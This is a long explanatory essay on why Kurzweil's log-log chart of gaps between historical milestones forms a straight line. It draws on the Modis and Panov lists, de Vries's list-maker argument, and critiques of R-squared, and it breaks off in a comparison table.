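# Why plotting the gaps between events against time before the present produces a straight line

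## The chart and the claim it is used to support

Several authors have tried to measure the pace of history by listing its great events, from the first galaxies or the first cells to the Internet, and counting the years between each event and the next. These gaps shrink from billions of years between the earliest events to a few dozen years or less between the latest. The best-known picture of this pattern is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

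*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots some twenty events, including the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal body plans more than 500 million years ago), the first primates, agriculture, the printing press and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows each event's time before present (T), and the vertical axis shows the gap (g), the number of years until the next event on the list. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and the next event, complex cells, but fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic and run from ten billion years down to ten. Kurzweil put the oldest events on the left, so the points descend, though they would climb if T grew to the right. Either way, they form what Kurzweil calls "a reasonably straight line (continual acceleration)".

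Kurzweil concluded from the line that change has sped up continuously since life began, and that technology continues the process of biological evolution. He had made this argument before the book, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), which held that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, doubles about every ten years. At that rate, he argued, the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected this acceleration to lead to the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. He also based this forecast on many other trends, such as the computing speed that a thousand dollars will buy.

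Soon after the book appeared, *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) objected that the chart's points stop about thirty years before publication. It extended the line to the summer of 2005 and arrived at one epoch-making invention a week. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on this kind of plot cannot validly be extended. He said the plot shows only that something accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs a chart with an ordinary time axis. The claim to examine is therefore about past acceleration.

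### How the plot works

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal numbers of years. If an axis one metre long covers the last ten billion years, everything since the invention of agriculture fits into about a thousandth of a millimetre at the end. A logarithmic axis avoids this by making equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 10 years to 100 is as long as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion, because both multiply by ten. Engineers call a step of this size a *decade*. A number's position on the axis is its base-ten logarithm, the power of 10 that equals the number, which is 3 for 1,000, 4 for 10,000 and about 4.04 for 11,000. A log-log plot has two logarithmic axes.

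Two neighbouring events are enough to make one point. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, whose list Kurzweil also plotted, dates agriculture to 11,000 years ago and the next milestone, the wheel and writing, to 4,907 years ago. The gap is 11,000 − 4,907 = 6,093 years. Agriculture therefore goes on the chart at T = 11,000 and g = 6,093, which is 4.04 decades along and 3.78 decades up. The wheel then gets a point of its own. Democracy and the Greek city-states follow it at 2,437 years ago, so its gap is 2,470 years. (The gap depends on the list as much as on the event. Without the wheel, agriculture would have had a gap of 8,563 years.)

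The slope of a line on a log-log plot is the number of decades it climbs for each decade it runs to the right. From the wheel to agriculture, T grows by a factor of 2.24 and the gap by a factor of 2.47. The logarithms of these factors are 0.35 and 0.39, and dividing the second by the first gives a slope of about 1.12 for this pair. A straight line through all the points has the equation

log g = a + b · log T,

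where b is the slope. This is the same as g = c · T^b, with c = 10^a. If b is one, the formula shrinks to g = c · T: an event ten times as long ago has a gap ten times as long after it. If great events had arrived at regular intervals, say one every million years, all gaps would be equal and the line would be flat, with a slope of zero. Any slope above zero means that the gaps get shorter towards the present. A slope of one is a particular kind of shortening, in strict proportion to T.

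### The Modis list

Kurzweil gave no source for the events on the first chart, but a second version in the book uses checkable dates from Modis (2002), *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. Modis had begun with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so Modis looked for other people's lists and ended up with thirteen sets: Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, another from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, eight more from books, articles and university websites, and one of Modis's own.

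The thirteen sets hold 302 dates in total. Modis sorted them into a histogram, a bar chart that counts how many dates fall into each stretch of time, or bucket. The buckets cover more years the further back they lie, and Modis chose them so that each would catch one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster gave the date of one "canonical milestone", so each date is an average of several events and several authors' opinions. This explains some odd entries, such as an asteroid impact 54.6 million years ago, although most of the source lists that mention it give about 65 million. It also means that the spacing of the milestones depends partly on the buckets. Buckets that widen in proportion to age favour milestones whose gaps do the same, although the clusters must be in the data for the sorting to work at all.

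Modis found 28 milestones. Kurzweil's chart omits the first, the Big Bang, leaving the 27 below. Times before present count back from 2000, the anchor date (the year treated as "now").

| No. | Milestone | Time before present, T (years) | Gap to next, g (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | 6 billion |
| 2 | Life on Earth, solar system | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| 3 | First complex cells, oxygen in the air | 2 billion | 1 billion |
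| 4 | First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million |
| 5 | Cambrian explosion, land plants | 430 million | 220 million |
| 6 | First mammals, birds, dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million |
| 7 | First flowering plants | 139 million | 84.4 million |
| 8 | First primates, asteroid impact | 54.6 million | 26.1 million |
| 9 | First hominids | 28.5 million | 12 million |
| 10 | First orangutan | 16.5 million | 11.4 million |
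| 11 | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million |
| 12 | First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.645 million |
| 13 | *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 |
| 14 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 |
| 15 | Human DNA types differentiate | 200,000 | 94,300 |
| 16 | Modern humans, burial of the dead | 105,700 | 69,900 |
| 17 | Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 |
| 18 | Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | 8,200 |
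| 19 | Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 |
| 20 | Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| 21 | Democracy, city-states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 |
| 22 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 |
| 23 | Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 |
| 24 | Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 |
| 25 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 |
| 26 | DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| 27 | Internet, human genome | 5 | none yet |

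The dates are less precise than they look. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, suspects that Modis drew up some of them a few years before 2000 and never adjusted them. Korotayev also treats a version that puts agriculture at 19,200 years ago as a misprint. But Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, again puts agriculture at 19,200 years ago, with fire-starting at 11,000, and Sagan's calendar, as Modis transcribed it, also puts agriculture at about 19,000. Swapping the dates of agriculture and fire-starting changes the labels but not the positions of the points. The 2024 list has a few other different numbers, such as 223 years for the industrial revolution and 2.1 billion for complex cells, but these changes are too small to see on a chart that spans nine orders of magnitude.

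The 27 dates give 26 gaps, because the Internet is last on the list. Each gap is shorter than the one before it, except that the gap after the first flowering plants is longer than the gap after the first mammals. A least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line, has a slope of 0.994. The gap after a milestone is typically a little over half the milestone's time before present.

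R-squared measures how closely the points follow a fitted line. It compares two sums, the squared vertical distances of the points from the line and their squared vertical distances from the average height of all the points. R-squared is one minus the ratio of the first sum to the second. It is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line does no better than the average. For the Modis list, with distances measured in factors of ten, the two sums are about 0.22 and 160, and R-squared is 0.9986. A typical gap still differs from its fitted value by about a quarter. That is a large error for a law of nature, but it barely lowers R-squared here because the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion.

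Modis drew a different conclusion from these dates than Kurzweil did. Modis assumed that all the milestones are about equally important, and defined importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next event. The added complexity is then a constant divided by the gap, so every value comes from the dates alone and is not an independent measurement. Modis plotted complexity against the number of the milestone (1, 2, 3 and so on) and fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-shaped logistic curve. The logistic curve fitted better and put the peak of change around 1990. Modis has held to this reading. Modis argued in a 2024 paper that the exponential curve predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021 and that none came. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) interprets the crowding of milestones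 "from fire to artificial intelligence" as a sign that the rise in complexity may soon slow.

### The chart upside down

Korotayev, a Russian anthropologist, redrew the chart with a different vertical axis: the rate of events, 1/g, in place of the gap. Agriculture, with its gap of 6,093 years, then stands for 1/6,093 of an event per year, or about one event in six thousand years. The logarithm of 1/g is the logarithm of g with a minus sign, so the new chart is the old one turned over. Points that climbed with a slope of one now fall with a slope of minus one, and they lie just as close to the line. Korotayev's equation for the Modis dates is roughly

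rate = 2 / (years left before 2029),

where 2029 is the year that makes the fit best. Two thousand years before that date the formula gives one great event per thousand years, and two hundred years before it, one per century.

A straight line of slope one on two logarithmic axes means that the rate of events is hyperbolic, a constant divided by T, and not exponential, as Kurzweil calls it. An exponential process doubles in a fixed time and makes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Kurzweil also printed the chart in that form, and there the points fall in a steep curve. On a hyperbola the rate doubles whenever T halves, which took 5,000 years starting from 10,000 years ago but only 100 years starting from 200 years ago. At T = 0 the formula gives infinity, which is what mathematicians mean by a singularity. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil explains the curve 1/x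 a few pages after the chart and does not connect the two.

Korotayev tried the same method on a second list, 20 "biospheric revolutions" that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled in Moscow at about the time Modis was working in Geneva. Panov's list runs from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, and includes the oxygen crisis, the Cambrian explosion, the reptiles, the mammals, stone tools, and the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. Panov and Modis had no sources in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

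The fitted lines are nevertheless almost the same. Korotayev found slopes of −1.003 for Modis and −1.01 for Panov, with R-squared values of 0.9989 and 0.9991. The best-fitting singularity dates are two years apart. Korotayev admits he had serious doubts about how both men selected, described and dated their events, and says this agreement removed them. It seemed to him to point to a simple law that has governed evolution on Earth for 4 billion years. But he does not expect a singularity, and argues that the acceleration has already given way to a slowdown, as it did in world population growth in the 1970s.

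### Fifteen lists and one question

Kurzweil (2006) reports that some people accused him of plotting only events that fit the line. His answer was a chart in his 2005 book that plots fifteen lists of events on the same axes. The points form a thicker band because the lists disagree about dates, but the band is still straight, and Kurzweil concludes that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He adds that most of the people who drew up these lists were not thinking about acceleration.

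The fifteen lists are less varied than they seem. Twelve are outside sets that Modis collected, two are his own, and the last, by Richard Coren, appears in an appendix to Modis's 2002 article. Kurzweil's next chart, of the canonical milestones, is not a separate test either, because Modis made those milestones by averaging lists already in the band. The Panov list is better evidence because it shares no sources with the others.

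Such lists still serve as evidence. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) cites historical milestones, along with world population and average income, as things that have grown faster than any exponential. Kurzweil, Modis and Korotayev disagree about what comes next, but all three take the shrinking gaps as a fact about the past. For Kurzweil and Korotayev, the strongest argument is that different lists give the same line. The lists may agree because they record the same acceleration. But almost any list of dates that reaches from the distant past to the present might give this line, because of how people choose great events and because T and g both come from a single column of dates.

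## Why evenly spaced dates on a logarithmic timeline give a line of slope one

Every gap on Kurzweil's chart is the difference between two dates on the same list, so anyone who knows how the dates become sparser further back in time can draw the chart without knowing which events they mark.

One rule of thinning gives a straight line of slope one exactly. Suppose that each event happened a fixed fraction r as long ago as the event before it. With r equal to one half, the dates might run 1,024 years ago, 512, 256, 128 and so on, down to 1 year ago. An event at time T has its successor at rT, so the gap is

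g = T − rT = (1 − r) · T.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which gives

log g = log T + log(1 − r).

The slope is one for every value of the fraction r, because r appears only in log(1 − r), which is the same for all the events and sets the height of the line.

In the halving example, the event 1,024 years ago has a gap of 512 years, so on base-10 logarithmic axes its point is at 3.01 horizontally and 2.71 vertically. The event 512 years ago has a gap of 256 years, which puts its point at 2.71 and 2.41. Each later event's point is 0.30 further left and 0.30 lower. The eleven dates therefore give ten points on a line of slope one, with an R-squared of exactly 1, although the dates are just powers of two.

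The logarithms of the dates themselves (3.01, 2.71, 2.41 and so on) also fall by the same amount each time. A fixed ratio between neighbouring dates is therefore the same thing as even spacing on a logarithmic timeline. The fraction r depends on how many events the list has for each factor of ten in time:

| Events per decade | r | Gap fraction, g/T | Distance of the line below g = T, in decades |
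|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.13 |

All four lists have the same slope. The list with thirty events per decade lies only about one decade below the list with one event per decade, on a chart that covers nine decades.

Real dates are less regular, and each event has its own gap fraction. The gap is still the gap fraction times T, whatever the dates are, so

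log g = log T + log(g/T)

holds for every event on every list. A point's height above or below the others is the logarithm of its gap fraction. The slope of a least-squares fit is then exactly one plus the slope of a fit of log(g/T) against log T. It departs from one only if the gap fractions drift upwards or downwards with age. On the Modis list the slope is 0.994, which means that the gap fractions fall by a little over one per cent for each factor of ten in age.

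### The list maker's ruler

Pierre de Vries, a technology-policy researcher, raised this objection to Kurzweil's chart on his blog, Deep Freeze 9, within months of the book's publication. His first post on the subject, *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), proposed that more people have more ideas. He found that the rate of Modis's milestones rose in step with world population over the last two thousand years. But population cannot explain the spacing of earlier milestones such as galaxies, complex cells and flowering plants, and de Vries suspected that this spacing came from the choices of the people who draw up the lists.

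The derivation followed eleven days later, in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006). De Vries imagined a list maker who wants to cover a very long time and also include recent events that readers know. On an ordinary timeline the recent events would overlap, so the list maker takes a ruler with ticks at powers of ten (10, 100 and 1,000 years ago) and scatters events evenly along it. Even scattering means that the logarithms of neighbouring dates differ by a constant, so the ratio of neighbouring dates is constant too. The gap from each event to the next, which is the "time to next event" on Kurzweil's vertical axis, is therefore a fixed fraction of the event's time before present, which is on the horizontal axis.

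De Vries supported the picture with a thought experiment. Someone living in 1600 would name as many great events from the previous hundred years as a modern author names from the twentieth century. The modern author reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the transistor for the twentieth. De Vries called this the Special Present fallacy, the belief that one's own moment in history is a privileged place to look from, just as Ptolemy believed the Earth was the centre of the universe.

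The algebra is correct, but the psychological explanation is a conjecture. De Vries did not examine how any particular list was compiled, and argued only that such a habit is more plausible than a mysterious effect of growing complexity. The post's only numerical check was a straight-line fit to the Modis dates on ordinary axes, with an R-squared of 0.7. This is a weak test because the few events older than a billion years almost determine the line, while everything since the first mammals is clustered near zero. De Vries also left open how much of the recent pattern comes from population and how much from the choice of events.

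Modis, at least, did use a ruler of this kind when sorting dates into buckets that widen with age.

### The gap fractions of the Modis and Panov lists

The gap fractions directly measure how close a list comes to even logarithmic spacing. On the Modis list they range from 0.34, after the first mammals, to 0.90, after the transistor. The median is 0.51, and 22 of the 26 lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

Counting the milestones also shows that they are spread roughly evenly across decades, meaning tenfold ranges of time before the present. The nine decades from ten billion years ago to ten years ago hold 3, 4, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 milestones. (A milestone on a boundary counts toward the more recent decade, and the Internet, 5 years before 2000, falls outside this range.) The first decade is nine billion years long and holds three milestones, while the last is ninety years long and holds two.

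The median also explains the 2 in Korotayev's formula for the rate of events. If a typical gap is 0.51 · T, then the rate 1/g is 1/(0.51 · T), or about 2/T. With Korotayev's unrounded constant of 2.054, the formula adds up to about 40 events between the Milky Way and the Internet, but the list has only 27. It overcounts because Korotayev plots the rate for each gap at the gap's older end, where events are still sparse. On the halving list, for instance, 1/g is 2/T at every date, but the smooth rate that would produce one event per halving is only 1.44/T, which gives a line with the same slope.

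Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* reproduces a formula in which Panov had already expressed the rule of the fixed fraction. It places event number n at 4 billion years divided by αⁿ before the singularity date. Panov called α the "coefficient of acceleration of historical time" and estimated it at 2.67, with a singularity date of 2004. Since α is 1/r, each event is 0.37 times as long ago as the one before, and the gap fraction is a constant 0.63. The formula puts the first three events after the origin of life at 1.5 billion, 560 million and 210 million years ago. Panov's list has the oxygen crisis at 1.5 billion, the Cambrian explosion at 590–510 million and the reptiles at 235 million. The match is much looser by the Neolithic revolution, event 12, which the formula puts at about 30,000 years ago and the list at 12,000 to 9,000.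 A factor of three is hard to see on this chart because its range is enormous.

The shorter list that Modis published in 2026 behaves the same way until its last step. It has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to artificial intelligence, and the first twelve gap fractions lie between 0.44 and 0.90. The thirteenth is 5.6 because Modis still counts time from the year 2000, which puts the Internet at 5 years before present and AI at minus 23, a gap of 28 years. If every event on the list came before the anchor date, no fraction could exceed 1, because the next event would always fall between T and zero.

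### Hyperbolic growth and exponential growth

The fixed-fraction rule has a smooth counterpart. If events arrive at a rate of

C / (t* − t),

where t is the date, t* is the singularity date and C is a constant, then the number of events between T₁ and T₂ years before t* is C · ln(T₁/T₂). (The natural logarithm, ln, uses the base e, about 2.718, where log uses 10.) The rate is a hyperbola, but the count of events grows only with the logarithm of time. Each factor of ten adds the same number of events, about 2.3 · C, whether it runs from ten billion years to one billion or from a hundred years to ten. Successive events in such a process, spaced so that the count rises by one each time, are in the constant ratio e^(−1/C), which is r.

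*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* plots the number of Modis and Panov events against the logarithm of time and fits the same logarithmic curve. The paper also distinguishes this case from world population, which several earlier authors had treated as the same phenomenon. Population followed a hyperbola until about the 1960s, whereas in the milestone lists only the rate of new milestones does, and their number rises far more slowly.

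Korotayev also fitted an exponential curve to the Modis dates and got an R-squared of 0.28, against 0.999 for the hyperbola. The best exponential has about 7 events per million years at present, and its rate doubles roughly every 700 million years. The rate is therefore almost constant over the whole of human existence, so the curve would space the milestones since the first stone tools evenly, about 140,000 years apart. A shorter doubling time would fit recent centuries but fail for earlier periods. If the rate doubled every ten years, as Kurzweil put it in 2001, today's rate would be about 10³⁰ times the rate a thousand years ago.

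On a hyperbola, the rate doubles each time T, the time left before the end, halves. A doubling therefore takes ten years only if it starts twenty years before the end, so Kurzweil's ten-year doubling can match the line on the chart only at that moment.

The name matters because each kind of curve implies a different future. In the email to Washington Monthly, Kurzweil wrote that neither an exponential nor a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially) reaches a mathematical singularity, although both reach "fantastic levels eventually". He was right about both curves, but the hyperbola on his own chart reaches infinity at T = 0, the year from which he chose to count.

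Some of the confusion comes from counting in events instead of years. The first of the two curves that Modis fitted in 2002 was exponential in the milestone's number on the list, with each gap about 0.47 times the one before. From this fit, Modis calculated that the next milestone would come after 13.4 years, and the following ones after further gaps of 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and 0.7 years. The gaps never reach zero, but their sum stays below 26 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1. All future milestones would therefore have had to happen before 2026. Modis regarded this as absurd and took it as a reason to prefer the other curve, which was logistic.

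### Other spacings and other slopes

Only one kind of list gives a slope of one. If the density of a list, meaning the number of listed events per year at time T before the present, falls as T^(−a), then a typical gap grows as T^a, because a gap is roughly one divided by the density. On the log-log plot this is a line of slope a. The constant a is called the density exponent and is unrelated to the intercept in the equation of the line.

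| Density exponent, a | Example dates (years ago) | Gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000, 900, 800, 700 | always 100 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 10,000, 9,801, 9,604 (the squares of 100, 99, 98) | about 2√T | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1,024, 512, 256 | T/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000,000, 500,000, 333,333 (a million divided by 1, 2, 3) | about T²/1,000,000 once T is well below a million | 2 |

Events dated at square numbers of years ago provide a check. The gap to the next event is 199 years at 10,000 years ago and 19 years at 100 years ago. When T grows by a factor of 100, the gap grows by a factor of about 10.5, so the slope is log 10.5 / log 100, or about 0.51.

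Fitting the line therefore estimates a. A slope near one means that the list has about as many events in each tenfold span of time before the present as in the next, and the count for the Modis list shows this without a plot. An exponential process has no single value of a. If the rate grows by a factor of e every billion years, the slope at T years before the present is T divided by a billion, which is a millionth for events a thousand years ago and reaches one only at a billion years. The points would lie flat for most of the chart and then bend sharply upwards.

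Once gaps are proportional to T, the line follows by algebra and carries no further information. But the algebra does not make them proportional, and many sequences of dates have other gaps. The patent office records every United States patent, so nobody has to judge which ones history will remember. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, the number of these patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, with no singularity. De Vries's argument shows that the habits of list makers would be enough to produce the line. It does not show that great events really came at any other pace, because real hyperbolic acceleration would give the same spacing.

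The lists that Modis collected are less regular than the milestones made from them. Modis and the biochemist Paul Boyer were the only contributors who answered the question directly by naming the 25 most significant milestones. Boyer put eleven dates between 4.8 and 2.1 billion years ago, for steps such as the arrival of water, photosynthesis and the use of oxygen. His next entry after the first land plants, 400 million years ago, is the first humans, 2.6 million years ago. The gap fractions on his list range from under 0.03 to over 0.99.

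Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar contains long stretches with a slope of zero. Modis's transcription has ten entries 40 million years apart, from the start of the Cambrian period, 570 million years ago, to the first mammals, 210 million years ago. Near the end it has eleven entries at intervals of 400 or 500 years, from the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer to the present. These intervals come from the calendar's format, which fits 15 billion years into one year, so that a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475. Modis noticed that in such stretches Sagan seemed to report one event per calendar day or second. The ruler argument applies here too, because evenly spaced ticks on an ordinary scale give equal gaps, and the slope is zero for as long as the spacing stays the same.

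These stretches disappear when Modis averages the lists. The canonical milestone dated 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, land plants, insects, amphibians, reptiles and trees. Sagan's calendar spreads the same developments over six entries between 570 and 330 million years ago. The calendar has thirteen entries between 570 and 82 million years ago, and all but one of the gaps are close to 40 million years. The canonical list has three milestones in that period, with gaps of 220, 71 and 84 million years.

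## Why almost any long list of dates falls near the line

Boyer's list is very uneven. Many of its dates are clustered early, and it jumps from spoken language, a million years ago, to writing, 5,000 years ago. Yet on Kurzweil's axes the least-squares line through its points has a slope of 0.88 and an R-squared of 0.96. (Three of the events share a date of 3.9 billion years ago and count as one, because a gap of zero has no logarithm.) The points fall near a line despite the uneven spacing because the chart leaves them little room to fall anywhere else.

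### The ceiling above the points

When every event on a list is in the past, the gap g from one event to the next cannot exceed T, the time from the earlier event to the present. The gap fraction g/T is therefore at most 1, and log g ≤ log T. No point can lie above the diagonal g = T, which rules out half the area of a square chart with the same scale on both axes, whichever events are chosen.

There is no such limit below the diagonal, but points rarely fall far below it. An event lies one decade (a factor of ten) below the diagonal if the next event follows after a tenth of the time left until the present. Agriculture, 11,000 years ago, would lie one decade below if an event of equal rank had followed after 1,100 years, and two decades below if one had followed after 110 years. On the Modis list, the wheel follows after 6,093 years, so agriculture lies only 0.26 decades below the diagonal.

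A single point can drop that far if two events fall close together, but a whole stretch of points stays there only if the list has many events. A list with a constant gap fraction of 0.1 has about 22 events for every factor of ten in age, and one with a gap fraction of 0.01 has about 229. A list that stayed one decade below the diagonal from ten billion years ago to ten years ago would therefore have about 200 events, and one that stayed two decades below would have about 2,000.

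Long gaps between events affect the plot even less than clusters do. The step from spoken language to writing in Boyer's list has a gap fraction of 0.995, so its point lies 0.002 decades below the diagonal. If the list had gone from spoken language directly to the Internet, the point would have been only 0.002 decades higher.

### Too few events for another slope

Other slopes are possible, but over this range of time they need far more events than any of these lists has. Dates at square numbers of years ago give a slope of one half, and 100,000 of them are needed to reach back ten billion years. One event every ten years gives a flat line and needs a billion dates. The Modis list has 27 dates, so it crosses its 9.3 decades (factors of ten) in 26 steps that average 0.36 decades. If all the steps were equal, each event would be 0.44 times as long ago as the one before, and every gap fraction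 would be 0.56. Real steps vary, but if some are short, the others must be longer on average to cover the same range, and long steps have gap fractions close to the maximum of 1.

Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and Vittorio Loreto give a number of this kind a physical meaning in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. In their model, new milestones arise from combinations of earlier ones, and a parameter α is the fraction of combinations that succeed. They obtain an α of 0.670 for the Modis list and 0.837 for the Panov list, and attribute the difference to the different events on the two lists. But each new event in this model multiplies the time left before the singularity by 1/(1 + α), which is 0.60 for Modis and 0.54 for Panov. A list maker who names more events for each tenfold drop in that time therefore gets a smaller α, regardless of what happened in evolution.

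### How far the slope can stray from one

We can calculate the largest tilt a fitted line can have when the gap fractions stay within fixed limits. Suppose they all lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Then log(g/T) lies between −1 and −0.046, so the points stay inside a band 0.95 decades high that runs parallel to the diagonal. Let H be the height of the band and L the length of the horizontal axis, both in decades, and let the points be evenly spread along the axis.

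The fitted slope is one plus the slope of log(g/T) against log T. A least-squares slope is the covariance of the two quantities (the average product of their distances from their means) divided by the variance of the horizontal one (its average squared distance from the mean). The covariance is largest when every point in the older half of the axis lies on one edge of the band and every point in the younger half on the other. Each point is then H/2 from the middle of the band and, on average, L/4 from the middle of the axis, so the covariance is HL/8. The variance of evenly spread points is L²/12. Dividing gives

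largest departure from a slope of one = (HL/8) / (L²/12) = 1.5 · H/L.

The 26 plotted Modis points run from 50 years to ten billion years, or 8.3 decades, so the slope can differ from 1 by at most 1.5 × 0.95 / 8.3, or about 0.17. The full list spans 9.3 decades, which would lower the limit to 0.15, but the Internet has no gap to plot. Even if the gap fractions jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway along the axis, the slope would stay between 0.83 and 1.17. The actual Modis gap fractions narrow that range to 0.92 to 1.08, and the fitted slope is 0.994.

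The formula depends on the even spread. If most of the dates fall in one short stretch, that stretch sets the effective length of the axis, and the slope can deviate more.

### What the logarithms hide

In *A Cute Gimmick* (Technology Liberation Front, 2006), a blogger who had just started Kurzweil's book called log-log charts "extraordinarily forgiving". Doubling or halving a value moves its point only slightly, so the points can easily look like a straight line. The blogger agreed that technology now changes faster than evolution did, but doubted that the chart proved much.

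Doubling a number adds 0.30 to its base-10 logarithm, so on a chart that fits nine powers of ten into nine centimetres, a gap twice as long moves its point by three millimetres. Modis dates the asteroid impact to 54.6 million years ago instead of 65 million, which misplaces it by less than a millimetre. The blogger, reading dates off Kurzweil's chart by eye, put the computer about 100 years ago. Electronic computers were then some sixty years old, so the error was about two millimetres.

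Disagreements between lists shrink in the same way. Boyer's list puts writing 5,000 years ago and the next event, the scientific method, 4,500 years later. Sagan's calendar puts the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer 4,800 years ago and the next event, the alphabet, 500 years later. These gaps differ by a factor of nine, but their points are about one centimetre apart on the chart. Kurzweil's band of fifteen lists can therefore look straight even though the lists disagree a good deal about the pace of history.

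### Why R-squared is so high

It impressed Korotayev that the Modis and Panov lists have almost the same R-squared, about 0.999. But values this high say little. *Remarks on R2* (2022) reproduces a formula from the statistician Cosma Shalizi for data that follow a straight line with slope a plus random noise:

R-squared = a² · V(X) / (a² · V(X) + V(noise)),

where V is the variance and X the horizontal variable. As X spreads out, R-squared approaches 1, however large the noise. Shalizi concludes that it "has little to do with the quality of the fit".

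For the Modis list, the root-mean-square vertical distance of the points from the fitted line is about 0.09 decades, so the noise has a variance of 0.0085. Points spread evenly along an axis of 8.3 decades have a variance of 8.3²/12, or 5.74. With a slope of one, the formula gives 0.9985, and the actual figure is 0.9986. The length of the axis and the scatter are therefore enough to reproduce the actual figure.

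Much worse data would also give a high R-squared on this axis. R-squared would be 0.985 if the line missed a typical gap by a factor of two, and 0.96 if it missed by a factor of three. Evenly spread points with gap fractions between 0.1 and 0.9 always give at least about 0.96, and even random dates can give more than 0.9. On an axis spanning only a factor of ten, the scatter of the Modis list would give 0.91, and misses by a factor of two would give 0.48.

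R-squared also measures the fit against a poor baseline, a horizontal line. For the Modis list, that line puts a gap of about 366,000 years after every event. Thirteen of the 26 events happened less than 366,000 years ago, so for half the list the line lies above the diagonal, where no point can be. Shalizi's *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015) shows with simulated data that a tilted straight line can fit much better than a flat one and still be the wrong model. He drew 200 points at a time from a curve that first falls and then rises, and the test overwhelmingly rejected the flat line in favor of the tilted one every time.

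Plotting the gap fraction instead of the gap gives a fairer comparison because it removes the part of the pattern that the ceiling forces on the data. The vertical distances from the points to the fitted line stay the same, but R-squared falls from 0.9986 to 0.03. This low value is not evidence against a hyperbolic law, because a law of constant gap fractions would also give an R-squared near zero, so R-squared is not a suitable test of whether such a law holds.

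Similar warnings appear in work on other subjects. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) concerns how quantities such as a city's output grow with its population, which researchers also fit with straight lines on log-log plots. An R-squared close to 1 does not show that the model could plausibly have produced these data, and a confidence interval for the slope is valid only if the model is right. *A Remark on Power Laws* (2006) rejects the same check for probability distributions, and the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* uses simulations to show that R-squared can come arbitrarily close to 1 when the model is entirely wrong.

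### The same dates on ordinary axes

De Vries's R-squared of 0.7 on ordinary axes probably comes from Modis's own set of 25 events, which gives 0.72. The 27 milestones give 0.996 on the same axes. In an earlier post, *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people*, de Vries mentions using the dates in Modis's article because the ones on Kurzweil's chart differ slightly. That article also contains the set of 25 events, which gives 0.995 on logarithmic axes.

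The four oldest of those 25 events, the Big Bang, the first stars, the first planets and the first life, account for more than 99 per cent of the squared misfit on ordinary axes. Modis puts the Big Bang 15 billion years ago and the first stars 12 billion, so the first gap is only 3 billion years, but the next one, from the first stars to the first planets, is 7.4 billion. No line can pass close to both points and also fit the others. Without the Big Bang, R-squared rises to 0.93. The 27 milestones have such a high R-squared because they leave out the Big Bang and because their three oldest gaps happen to be 6, 2 and 1 billion years, after events 10, 4 and 2 billion years ago.

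### Lists that miss the line

A list can miss the line if it covers only a few decades, or if its events come at short, steady intervals over much of the axis. Two of the lists that Modis collected miss it this way. The physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk compiled 23 events for *Scientific American*, eleven of them at least 3.9 billion years old. Their list ends with *Homo sapiens* 100,000 years ago, and the event before that is 50 million years old. Another list, based on the book *From Lucy to Language*, covers 14 human species and their relatives, from 4.4 million to 100,000 years ago.

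| List | Points | Decades the points cover | Slope | Typical distance from the line (decades) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis milestones | 26 | 8.3 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.999 |
| Modis's own set of 25 | 24 | 8.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.995 |
| Sagan | 46 | 7.5 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
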